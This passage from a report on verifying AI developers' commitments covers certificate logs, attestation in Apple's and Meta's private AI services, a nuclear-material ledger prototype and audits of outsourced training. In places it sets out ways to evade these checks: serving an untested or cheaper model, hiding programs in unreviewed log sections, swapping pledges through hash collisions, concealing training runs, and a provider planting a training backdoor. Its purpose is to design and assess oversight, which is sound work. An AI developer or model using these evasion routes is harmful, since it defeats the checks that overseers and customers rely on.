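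### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even if everyone sees the same log, somebody still has to read it. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept a user's traffic, could have impersonated the service if the user's software trusted Fina.

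| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 18, 2024 | The first certificate becomes valid. Fina revokes it 33 minutes later |
| May 24, 2025 | Fina issues the oldest of the three certificates that are still valid in September |
| September 1, 2025 | Somebody posts about the certificates on the forum Hacker News |
| September 2–3 | Cloudflare receives two reports through its security programme and misjudges both |
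| September 3 | A report on a public mailing list reaches the right team, which declares an incident. Microsoft blocks the certificates that evening |
| September 4 | Fina revokes the last three |

If the first certificate entered the logs on the day it became valid, as is usual, the evidence had been public for 563 days when Cloudflare acted. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates, some of them within minutes, but it had kept issuing new ones. The certificate from May 2025 was usable for 102 days. The log entries were conspicuous, because they named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the other addresses on them did not exist.

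Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates CT logs itself and sells its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. Cloudflare lists three failures. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had too many certificates of its own to review by hand and had not built good enough filters. It had not switched on alerts for every domain because of all the false alarms. The team replied 34 minutes after the mailing-list report arrived.

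Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla do not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Cloudflare still calls the discovery lucky. Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these unlogged and they would have worked equally well for an attack.

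A case from October 2026 shows how useful the logs can be. The CA eMudhra had incorrectly generated the private keys of eight of its issuing certificates, so anyone could work out the keys from the certificates. A researcher named Wayne proved this by using each key to sign the message "We have a problem here". An attacker could have worked out the keys at any time since April 2025 and then impersonated any website. But according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the logs contain no certificates issued with those keys in that period, so nobody can have used the keys against browsers that enforce CT. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys on the day of Wayne's report.

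The absence of entries is evidence here only because the browsers would have rejected an unlogged certificate. For software that does not enforce CT, the empty logs prove nothing. Similarly, if nobody refuses unlogged training runs, a developer's log with no large run in March does not show that none took place.

### Retiring a log

A log can also fail without any dishonesty. In 2021 a single flipped bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log left it unable to produce valid proofs. The operator of an ordinary database would have corrected the error, but once a log's operator has signed a root, they cannot correct an entry beneath it without appearing to rewrite history, so the log had to stop accepting certificates.

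Browser makers decide what happens when a log fails or closes. Google keeps a list of approved logs and can mark such a log "retired" from a certain date. Under Chrome's policy, *Certificate Transparency*, an SCT from that log still counts if the log issued it before that date, so websites don't all need new certificates at once. But the log itself writes the date on the SCT, so someone who stole a retired log's private key could sign a new SCT and backdate it. Chrome therefore also requires at least one SCT from a log that it still approves.

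CT can retire a log because it has many others and none is indispensable. A developer that recorded its promises in a single log would need to copy them and the log's last signed root to another log before the first one closed, so that readers could check the copy.

### How long the evidence lasts

An old log's value as evidence depends on its signatures, which show who made a promise or published a root, and its hashes, which show that the entries have not changed. Either can fail without the other, and recent news concerns the signatures.

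In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

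The statement does not name the weakened algorithms. But two days earlier, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) had announced that Chrome would stop trusting CAs' keys of a type called P-256 from March 15, 2027. Hurst estimated from the public CT logs that about a quarter of the web's current certificates depend on such keys. Nobody has said publicly what is wrong with P-256, so its connection with the companies' findings is a plausible inference. A weakness in P-256 would matter for CT because the original protocol requires logs to sign with either P-256 or an older method, RSA.

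If forging a log's signature became practical, a forger could produce SCTs and roots with any date. An operator caught with two conflicting roots could also claim that one was forged. Even old signatures would stop being reliable evidence, unless a reader could show that they existed before the attack became feasible. But the hashes would still work, so if a witness, a newspaper or a blockchain had recorded a root in 2026, an inclusion proof leading to that root would be as convincing in 2036 as before.

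The first attacks on a weakened hash function usually produce a collision, which is a pair of documents with the same hash, both chosen by the attacker. Finding a second document that matches the hash of an existing one is much harder. Researchers published a collision for SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2017, but nobody has publicly found a second document to match an existing SHA-1 hash. An honest entry in an old log would therefore remain safe for some time. But a developer writes its own pledges, so it could use a collision to prepare a strict and a lenient version with the same hash, log that hash, and later produce whichever version it preferred. To prevent this, the record-keeper has to rehash all the original documents with a stronger function, and have outsiders record the new root, before collisions become practical for the old function.

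The web can tolerate ageing algorithms because its certificates expire quickly. Most last 90 days, and no new one can last more than 200 (Hurst 2026, *Where else does P-256 live?*). Browser makers can impose a deadline, and renewal is mostly automatic. The American system for verifying callers' phone numbers is worse off because it relies on P-256 root keys that run until 2035 or later. A log of AI developers' promises would be more like the phone system, since somebody may want to prove in 2035 what a company promised in 2026.

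A blockchain would not avoid the problem. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the National Security Agency's list of algorithms that operators of sensitive US systems should look for. The list includes elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and so includes the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum users sign with. It also includes pairing-based cryptography, which Ethereum's validators use for their votes. Garrett cautions that an algorithm's presence on the list does not mean that it is broken. If these signatures did fail, Bitcoin's old blocks would be better protected than Ethereum's. A forger could steal bitcoins but would still have to solve the hash puzzles again to rewrite history, whereas Ethereum's finality depends on the validators' signatures.

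### Certificates that are log entries

Post-quantum signatures are large. A P-256 signature takes up 64 bytes, while a signature from ML-DSA-65, one of its likely successors, takes up 3,309. A certificate and its SCTs contain several signatures, so switching to post-quantum ones would make the opening exchange between browser and website from five to more than twenty times its present size, according to *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (Cao, 2026).

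Browser makers intend to avoid most of this with Merkle Tree Certificates. The CA puts its certificates into a tree and signs only the root, which may cover millions of them. The website then sends the browser an inclusion proof instead of a chain of signatures. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) notes another benefit, that a CA cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. Under CT, a CA could issue first and log later or never. But the CA now keeps the log of its own conduct, as an AI developer would, so co-signatures from outside witnesses matter more.

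Google and Cloudflare began testing the design on real traffic behind ordinary certificates. Google planned to bring in established log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and more CAs in the third. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the certificates by the end of March and has brought its whole post-quantum migration forward from 2029 to the end of 2027 (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026).

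The new algorithms may need replacing as well. In July 2026 an Anthropic model helped find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack affected no system in use. But anyone who sets up a log for ten-year promises should expect to change its algorithms at least once in that time.

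### Compared with a blockchain

| Property | Public blockchain | Certificate Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can detect changes to old entries | Yes | Yes, if they keep roots and compare them |
| Independent parties hold copies | Yes, as part of the design | Yes, but only if monitors or mirrors choose to |
| All readers get one agreed list | Yes, once an entry is final | No, each log has its own list |
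| Anyone can add an entry | Yes, for a fee | No, logs accept only certificates from CAs they recognise |
| The record can do without any particular institution | Largely | No, browser makers choose the logs and enforce the rules |
| The record can hold and pay out money | Yes, through a smart contract | No |

CT does not need an agreed list because certificates do not conflict with one another. If one log has a certificate that another lacks, nobody has to decide which log is right. Most developer commitments do not conflict either. One company's declaration about a training run does not contradict another company's, and when a company revises its own pledge, the order of entries in a single log shows which version came first.

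Separate logs are not enough when money is involved, because a developer could pledge the same deposit in two of them. Each log would be internally consistent, but one of the two beneficiaries would go unpaid. Preventing this requires either one institution that keeps the account or a group of computers that agree on a single order of events. A bank can be that institution if both beneficiaries trust it.

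## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software is running

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), an AI service, the user's device does not send requests to servers running unlogged software, just as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate.

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, such as summarising an email. The model has to read the request unencrypted, so the owner of an ordinary server could keep a copy. Apple introduced the service in 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute*, where it promises to use the data only to answer the request, to delete it afterwards and to keep it from Apple's staff. It also promises that devices will send requests only to servers whose software outsiders can inspect. This is a developer commitment about deployment that a program enforces every time someone uses the service.

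### From the software image to the request

A new version of the software goes through these steps:

1. Apple builds a software image, a package that contains the operating system and the programs that run the model.
2. Apple enters the hashes of all the code in a public append-only log.
3. A server starts up with the new image. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, allows only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add more while the server is running.
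4. The server produces an attestation, a statement signed by hardware that says which software the machine is running.
5. The user's device checks that the server's key has a valid certificate and that the hashes in the attestation match a release in the log.
6. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only a small group of such servers can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.
7. Apple publishes the image within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if the relevant software updates come out sooner. Researchers can then hash it, compare the result with the log and look for faults.

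Without the sixth step, Apple could log one program and run another, and researchers would have no way to tell. Because devices refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't logged, Apple has to log its software before using it to serve users. The log is therefore complete, meaning that it omits nothing it should contain, at least for the servers that answer users' requests. The device enforces this rule as a smart contract would, relying on the chip as its oracle for which software the server is running.

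Devices accept a new release as soon as it is in the log, but researchers may have to wait up to 90 days for the image, so Apple could run harmful software in the meantime. The threat of later exposure protects users during this wait, because the log entry works like a hash commitment. Apple would eventually have to publish the harmful image or explain why it had published nothing that matched the hash.

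Apple also writes the device software that refuses unverified servers. With web certificates, browser makers mostly check other companies' work, but Apple makes both the device and the server and could remove the check in an update. Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing if it did. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that it does use the published protocol.

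### What users still have to trust

| Who or what | What could go wrong | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The server's chip | Someone extracts its key and signs false attestations | Apple photographs the components in detail before sealing each server, and checks them again at the data centre |
| Apple, which controls the keys | Apple certifies a machine that does not work as described | An outside observer monitors the hardware checks |
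| The log's keeper | Some devices see an entry that researchers never see | Readers can compare copies, or witnesses can co-sign the log |
| The inspectors | They miss a fault or lose interest | Apple pays for reports of flaws and provides a simulated server to test |
| The user's device | An update removes the check | Researchers can examine the update |

The second row drew criticism as soon as Apple announced the service. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's commentary, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign it. No log can settle this, because the weak point is what happens in a factory or data centre before the server first signs anything. Apple therefore uses trusted third parties, including the observer of the hardware checks and the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Ernst & Young examined the controls over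 the system that brings servers into service, for the year to April 30, 2026 (Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026)). PCC thus combines a public record with private inspection and uses no blockchain.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where the servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a key stolen from one manufacturer would not be enough to fake it. This partly answers Trail of Bits, although Apple still approves all the software and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and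 Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that outsiders can inspect the source code of the software that hosts PCC on Google's machines.

Inspecting the logged software is difficult because Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of their source code. Researchers also cannot compile that code into the same file that Apple logged, so they cannot tell whether the source they read matches the program. Dittmar and colleagues found a case where the two apparently differ. PCC limits how often a device can send requests by using digital tokens that do not reveal who owns the device. The published source code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but the real servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. A "one-time" token also worked between two and five times. The gateway that should reject used tokens is outside the group of servers that attest to their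 software, so the log does not cover it.

Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, offer a way to grade such systems. Their draft, written at Google, expired on December 5 and is not an adopted standard. It asks how easily an outsider could prove a company's claim false, and has five levels:

1. The program is public.
2. Outsiders can also run it.
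3. The source code is public.
4. Outsiders can also rebuild the exact program from the source.
5. A formal mathematical proof of the security properties is available.

A system gets the grade of its weakest part. PCC would probably get a 2, since researchers can run its software images but have only some of the source code.

Software that matches the log can still be faulty. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for a flaw in PCC found with Apple's simulated server. A match is also not evidence that the model behaves safely. A device will send requests to a model that gives dangerous medical advice if the model's hash is in the log.

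### Who keeps the log

Apple publishes the log of its own software, but an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the log for Meta's Private Processing, a similar service that can summarise WhatsApp messages. Meta's guide *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains that Meta sends Cloudflare the hash of each new program. Cloudflare makes sure that the entry is unique, adds a timestamp and signs it. NCC Group's outside security review, *Public Report* (2025), also names Cloudflare as the log's keeper. The WhatsApp app contains Cloudflare's public key and rejects any server whose software lacks Cloudflare's signature.

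Meta therefore needs Cloudflare's help to backdate an entry or hide one from researchers. This is the main benefit of an outside keeper for a developer that records its own promises. But Cloudflare receives only a hash, so it cannot tell whether the program does what Meta says it does. According to Meta's guide, the log is also not based on a Merkle tree, so readers cannot request the short proofs that certificate logs supply and have to trust Cloudflare not to change or delete old entries. The same log could have an outside keeper, a Merkle tree and witnesses.

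Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) quotes Google's promise of the same privacy users expect from on-device processing. Google already has a public log for some of its Android apps. It adds the entries itself, in a separate process from signing the apps, so a thief with the signing key would have to break into the log too. This protects users against people who attack Google. If Private AI Compute's log works the same way, users get less protection against Google itself, unless outsiders keep copies of the log and compare them.

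Trail of Bits also reviewed Meta's system, and two of the problems it rated high-severity concern the log. Outsiders could not rebuild Meta's software images, which made independent review harder. The system also did not enforce the log's namespaces, the separate sections for programs, models and other files. Meta shows researchers its programs but keeps its models secret, so without enforcement it could have logged a program in a secret section, where no researcher would examine it, and then run it. According to the current guide, the app rejects entries from the wrong namespace.

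### The limits of attestation hardware

Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can make an ordinary computer appear to be a protected one. A security practitioner who supports the technology and praises PCC writes in the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) that the list of hardware vulnerabilities grows every year and that the attestation infrastructure "does not work at scale".

Meta's guide discloses several weaknesses in its hardware. AMD, which makes the processors, does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as the timing of memory access. The NVIDIA chips that run the model do not encrypt their memory or the data they send each other when several work together. To protect that data, Meta relies partly on the speed of the connections between chips and on the fact that nobody sells equipment to tap them. NVIDIA's newer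 Blackwell chips can encrypt these connections, and Apple's servers at Google use them.

Most of these attacks require physical access to the machine. That is reassuring for a cloud customer worried about hackers, but much less so for someone checking an AI developer's promise, because the developer may own the building that houses the machine. Apple also designed PCC's defences against a different kind of attacker. It hides users' identities from the systems that choose a server, so that nobody can steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. This would not stop a developer from saving money by serving everyone a cheaper model, because the developer would not need to single anyone out.

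Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments. A company that risks a lawsuit over a false attestation is a weaker attacker than a government. For most developer commitments, current hardware would probably make cheating expensive and risky, which is better than relying on the company's word alone.

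### Whether the served model is the tested model

An outside tester's report on model M is useful to customers only if they are served M, which they currently have little way to check. Dittmar and colleagues could investigate which model PCC was serving only by asking it questions. They repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, got the same results, and concluded that the model had not changed. They also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the method Apple reported in 2024, which gives five worked examples before each question, the model did noticeably worse than in Apple's published results. The questions, settings or prompt wording may have differed, or Apple may have been serving a slightly different model from the one it tested. The researchers thought the settings were the most likely cause but could not rule out a different model.

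Attestation could settle the matter without revealing M's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in protected hardware during both testing and use. Combined with a log, this would work as follows:

1. The developer logs a hash of M's weights and of everything else that affects its answers.
2. The tester examines M on a server that attests to having loaded files with that hash.
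3. The tester signs a report that includes the hash.
4. Customers' software sends requests only to servers that attest to the same hash.

The tester can question M in the second step without being able to copy it. Meta already has much of what the first and fourth steps require. It keeps its models and system prompts (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) secret but logs their hashes, and its servers load these files only after checking them against the log. The user's phone checks the server that receives the request, and that server checks the one that runs the model. But Meta's arrangement lacks a tester's signature, so a phone would accept an untested model as long as Meta had logged it.

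Customers' software would therefore have to check for the tester's signature as well as the log entry. This rule could also enforce a developer's promise not to release M before the tester has reported, but only for customers who apply it. The developer could still run an untested M for its own staff, or for a customer that had agreed to skip the check. Google Cloud offers other companies ready-made software that checks a server's attestation before sending a prompt, so a company no longer has to be Apple's size to make that check.

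### Secret weights and frequent updates

A plain hash is enough to keep new weights secret, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. But if the developer uses a model that anyone can download, an outsider could identify it by hashing a copy and comparing the hashes. The hash also has to reflect how the files are arranged. Trail of Bits found that Meta's hashes of secret files did not preserve the file structure, so two different arrangements of the same data might have had the same hash.

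Researchers can search PCC's published programs for faults, but they cannot search secret weights, which would not reach even the lowest of the five levels in Google's draft. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes review by the company itself, by a third party and by the wider community. A developer could publish its code and show its weights only to the tester. The public would then have to trust the tester's competence as well as its honesty, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing AI models immature.

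Updates are a bigger obstacle, because even a harmless one gives the file a new hash. Suppose the tester needs four weeks and the developer revises M's system prompt every week. By the time the report on the first version appears, customers are using the fifth. Meta's log has twelve namespaces, including separate ones for the model, the prompts, the base software and a list of trending topics. Meta updates the base software weekly and the models irregularly, so a report on the exact combination of all these files would be out of date within days.

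The tester could instead approve the parts separately. It might require the hash of the weights to stay the same for six months, require a short automatic test for each new prompt, and allow security repairs without a test. Deciding which group a change belongs in takes judgement, so the trusted third party has to do it. A developer would be tempted to describe a large change as a security repair.

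The tester also needs a way to withdraw its approval if it later finds a problem. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn files every three hours, and phones reject a server that uses any file on it. Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours, so a server that held back the newest list could keep using a withdrawn model for about a day.

Cryptography may eventually make the special hardware unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement, such as that a particular answer came from the model whose hash it published, without revealing anything else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes how such proofs could catch a company that charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. Methods existed for separate stages such as training and answering, but Balan, Learney and Wood knew of no system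 that connected all the stages, and the amount of computation required was a major difficulty.

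## Nuclear material declarations on a shared ledger

Until such proofs become practical, a developer that wants a figure checked but kept secret has to show it to an inspector. Nuclear power companies have done this for decades. They declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and the declarations stay confidential because they can reveal where the material is and when it is moved.

SLAFKA is a prototype that puts these declarations on a blockchain. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, built it with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Stimson Center announced it in *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020).

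### How Finland accounts for its material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Usually a plant's operator reports to a national authority, the authority reports to the IAEA, and the IAEA sends inspectors to compare the reports with the material. Finland's operators also report directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors. STUK, the Finnish authority, keeps the national accounts and made 41 inspections in 2021, none of which found signs of undeclared material (Peri, 2022, *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland*).

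For accounting, each site consists of one or more "material balance areas", and operators record whatever enters or leaves each area. Suppose a store held 1,000 kg of uranium at the last count and has since received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg. Its book inventory is 1,050 kg. If the operator now measures 1,048 kg, the missing 2 kg are "material unaccounted for", as defined in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). A small difference may be a measurement error, but a large one needs an explanation.

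A transfer between two areas produces two reports, one from the shipper and one from the receiver, and somebody has to pair them, a task called transit matching. According to *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019), the IAEA's software matched 95% of domestic reports but only 25% of foreign ones, and analysts matched the rest by hand. STUK ran its own script to match domestic shipments. STUK, the Commission and the IAEA did not compare the balances in their databases, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time.

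STUK also had reason to worry about its records because Finland plans to bury its spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, in the Onkalo repository. Once the tunnels are closed, inspectors can no longer reach the fuel, so the records have to stay reliable for generations. STUK gave Onkalo a favourable safety assessment in August 2026, when the operator was still waiting for its licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

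### A transfer in SLAFKA

SLAFKA models a fictional country with two power companies, a repository and three regulators. Each participant acts through a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger. A smart contract determines what each participant may do.

| Participant | Can write | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies and repository | Changes to batches they own | Their own batches and those on the way to them |
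| National and regional regulators | Little except the result of an inspection | All batches and their history |
| International regulator | Little except the result of an inspection | The same, but without the exact location inside an area |

A batch of spent fuel moves from a power company to the repository as follows:

1. The power company enters the batch's name and destination. The smart contract checks that the company owns the batch and marks it "in transit".
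2. The repository's operator sees that a batch is on its way, but cannot change anything in the record yet.
3. When the fuel arrives, the operator confirms receipt and enters where it has put the batch. It cannot alter the weight that the power company declared.
4. If the operator measures a different weight, it adds a separate entry for the new measurement.
5. An inspector examines the fuel and marks the batch as verified. As the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* explains, only a regulator can do this. Any later change to the batch removes the mark.

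Both companies act on the same record, so nobody has to search for a matching pair of reports. A batch that never arrives stays marked "in transit", which regulators can see at once. An ordinary report of a change can take 30 to 60 days to reach the IAEA.

This works only when both companies use the ledger. SLAFKA cannot delete a batch that goes abroad, so it lists the national regulator as the nominal owner and records the destination country. The foreign buyer never confirms receipt. SLAFKA therefore automated domestic matching, which existing software already did fairly well, and left out the foreign transfers that cause most of the manual work. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier prototype by some of the same researchers that did model two countries.

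### Why the ledger was permissioned

SLAFKA runs on Hyperledger Fabric, software for permissioned blockchains, which admit only known and approved participants. A public blockchain would have let anyone copy the records. Encryption could hide their contents at first, but someone could keep a copy until the algorithm was broken, and Finland's fuel will stay underground far longer than most encryption algorithms remain secure.

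Bitcoin's designers also wanted to avoid having a central authority, but hundreds of safeguards agreements make the IAEA the central authority here. Pattengale and Farley built a similar system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described in *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (2019). They wanted the IAEA to decide who could join, partly so that it would be clear who was responsible for repairs. Frazar and colleagues also objected to public blockchains because they thought countries were highly unlikely to pay for their reporting in cryptocurrency.

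Approving the participants does not keep their records secret from one another. Fabric can send a record only to the nodes that need it, but SLAFKA's builders did not use this feature. They relied on the smart contract to refuse queries from unauthorized participants. Since every node keeps a copy of the ledger, a power company with some technical skill could probably have read a competitor's records from its own disk. The builders had not set out to make the prototype secure, and SLAFKA demonstrated the confidentiality rules without showing that they would stop participants from reading each other's records.

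### What the trial tested

The trial used no real data. According to the Stimson Center's *Safeguards Program Attends SLAFKA project kick-off* (2019), it was meant to introduce operators and STUK to the technology. The trial showed that a blockchain can store the required information, give participants different permissions and produce reports in a standard format.

SLAFKA did not test whether independent parties could stop one another from making invalid entries. In a finished system, several nodes would have to approve each transaction, which would most clearly distinguish it from an ordinary database. In SLAFKA, only the node that proposed a transaction confirmed that it was valid. The web interface blocked entries that broke the rules, but a company that bypassed it could in theory have approved its own invalid entries. The builders left out a stricter procedure because nobody had yet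 worked out who should approve what.

The team concluded that a permissioned ledger could meet the reporting and confidentiality requirements and help inspectors notice missing material sooner. It did not expect the ledger to replace inspections. It also saw a legal difficulty with continuous reporting. Operators normally correct their figures before they submit a monthly report, and on a live ledger it is unclear which entry counts as the official declaration. The team suggested a company could keep a private ledger for daily movements and copy the corrected figures to the shared one.

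Nothing public suggests that anyone has adopted SLAFKA. Finland could not easily have done so alone, because its reporting rules are European, and the pandemic prevented the team from demonstrating the prototype to the Commission in person. The newest item on the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Prototype* page is from November 2021. Lång (2022), *Report of STUK Activities in FINSP, IPNDV and GICNT Initiatives in 2021*, lists seals, tags and fuel measurement among Finland's technical projects for the IAEA at the end of 2021, but no ledger. In July 2025, new European rules replaced the ones on which SLAFKA was based. The European Commission's (2025) summary of the changes mentions electronic reporting and new forms for underground repositories, but not a shared ledger.

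### Could a signed database have done it?

Finland has three inspectorates that operators already accept. Under the Wüst and Gervais test, any one of them would make a blockchain unnecessary if it were always online. Researchers who favoured the technology also had doubts about the need for it. Frazar, Jarman and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory study on potential safeguards applications for shared ledger technology*, thought that modern databases might be as good or better for efficient and timely reporting. Pattengale and Farley called their system's functions "essentially no different" from those of a database.

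Pattengale and Farley's system tracked steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used to make nuclear fuel. They simulated 75,000 shipments and receipts and concluded that the system could easily handle the 150,000 expected worldwide each year. Any ordinary database could also handle that rate, about one entry every three and a half minutes, so speed was no reason to choose a shared ledger.

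The better argument for a ledger is that nobody can change the record unnoticed. For their 2019 prototype, Frazar and colleagues identified three benefits: immediate matching of reports, a score that helps inspectors decide what to examine, and a tamper-proof record of the IAEA's own attempts to match them. They acknowledged that existing software could provide the first two, but argued that only a blockchain could provide the third. However, Certificate Transparency provides much the same protection without a blockchain, as long as outsiders keep copies of the log's root and compare them.

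STUK could do something similar with a database:

1. The shipper signs its declaration, and the receiver signs its confirmation.
2. STUK adds both to an append-only log and gives each company a signed receipt.
3. Every day, STUK sends the log's latest root to the Commission and the IAEA, which check that the log has only grown and co-sign the root.

STUK could not forge a company's declaration without the company's private key, and could not remove one without contradicting a root that the other inspectorates hold. The companies would not need nodes, so none would have a copy of a competitor's records. For a single country with accepted inspectors, this design seems better than SLAFKA on confidentiality and no worse on integrity.

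A ledger is more attractive when the participants distrust the inspector. Frazar and colleagues noted in 2017 that some countries suspected the IAEA of letting politics influence its inspections. Such a country might want a record that the IAEA could not rewrite, and might also refuse to let a rival country keep it. An AI developer could have the same worry about a foreign regulator. Signed receipts and outside witnesses would still protect the developer against a changed record, but only if the parties could agree on who should run the log. A country that thinks the IAEA chooses its inspections unfairly would gain little from proof that the IAEA's files are intact.

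### What matching can and cannot reveal

The 2019 prototype's matching method handles reports that nearly agree. A shipment and a receipt are candidates for a match if they name the same batch, the same element and the corresponding areas. The pair starts with a score of 1 and loses points if the weights, dates or numbers of items differ. Experts set the size of each penalty and how much difference to tolerate, initially 60 days for the dates. A pair that falls below the threshold counts as a partial match, and the IAEA can see which difference caused it.

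Matching compares declarations with each other, so it can catch a lie only if the other party does not repeat it. If a power company declares that it shipped 48 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) and the repository confirms 47, the pair loses points and an inspector knows to look for the missing one. If both declare 47, the declarations match perfectly, even if a 48th assembly went somewhere else. If neither declares anything, there is no pair to score. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA whom Pattengale and Farley quote, listed the use of an undeclared cylinder at an inspected plant among ways to divert material, and even a perfect ledger of declared cylinders would not include that cylinder.

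When a developer declares the number of operations in a training run, there is often no second party to confirm the figure. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills could contradict a false figure. If it owns the data centre, there may be nobody outside the company with a record to compare. In either case, an undeclared run would leave no mismatch if neither the developer nor any cloud provider reported it.

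Even two honest parties may not want to show each other their records. Frazar and colleagues' prototype could match entries only if the national authorities could read one another's, which the researchers said would not be feasible in practice. Pattengale and Farley suggested secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties check, for example, whether their numbers match without revealing them. They did not build it, and noted that such ideas would probably also work with an ordinary database.

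### Where the comparison with computing fails

Nuclear inspectors can check declarations against the material itself because it is still there. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, 2025) describes two ways STUK can check spent fuel before burial. One uses gamma radiation to make an image of the rods inside an assembly, which can reveal a missing or dummy rod. The other counts neutrons with and without a cadmium liner, which reduces the number that bounce back into the fuel. If the assembly contains fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, the count is lower with the liner in place. This method readily shows whether fissile material is present, but working out how much is harder. Inspectors can also seal a container and check on a later visit whether anyone has opened it.

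Operations on a chip leave no material for an inspector to weigh. An inspector can count a developer's chips, and could seal some of them, but the count gives only an upper limit on X. Ten thousand chips would look the same after a month of training a model, answering customers' questions or standing idle.

Accounting for nuclear material also differs from accounting for computing power and model weights. If 2 kg of uranium are missing from a store, they must be somewhere, unless the measurement was wrong. An inspector cannot find unused chip time by looking for it later, because it no longer exists. A batch of fuel leaves one site when it moves to another, whereas a developer can send a copy of a model's weights to a second data centre and keep the original. A ledger that shows one owner and one location for each batch of fuel would therefore be misleading if used for models.

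A finished training run is like spent nuclear fuel already buried at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository, because nobody can go back and measure it. Finland plans to measure the fuel before burying it. Similarly, somebody would have to take readings of a training run while the chips were running.

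## Auditing outsourced AI training through a blockchain

Someone with the right files can check a finished training run by repeating parts of it and comparing the results. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for customers who hire a provider to train an existing open model further on their own data. The provider could skip some of the work or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with certain inputs. OVIG is a form of hybrid enforcement because the hashes and the payment go through a blockchain, while the training, the files and the checking stay off it.

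In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates a gradient (how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's error) and adjusts the weights. A checker who repeats a step will get slightly different numbers even if the provider was honest, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. Hashes of the results therefore won't match, so OVIG instead accepts differences up to a limit, which Su and colleagues call the boundary.

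### From the boundary to the payment

Take a run of one million steps, in 500 intervals of 2,000 steps each:

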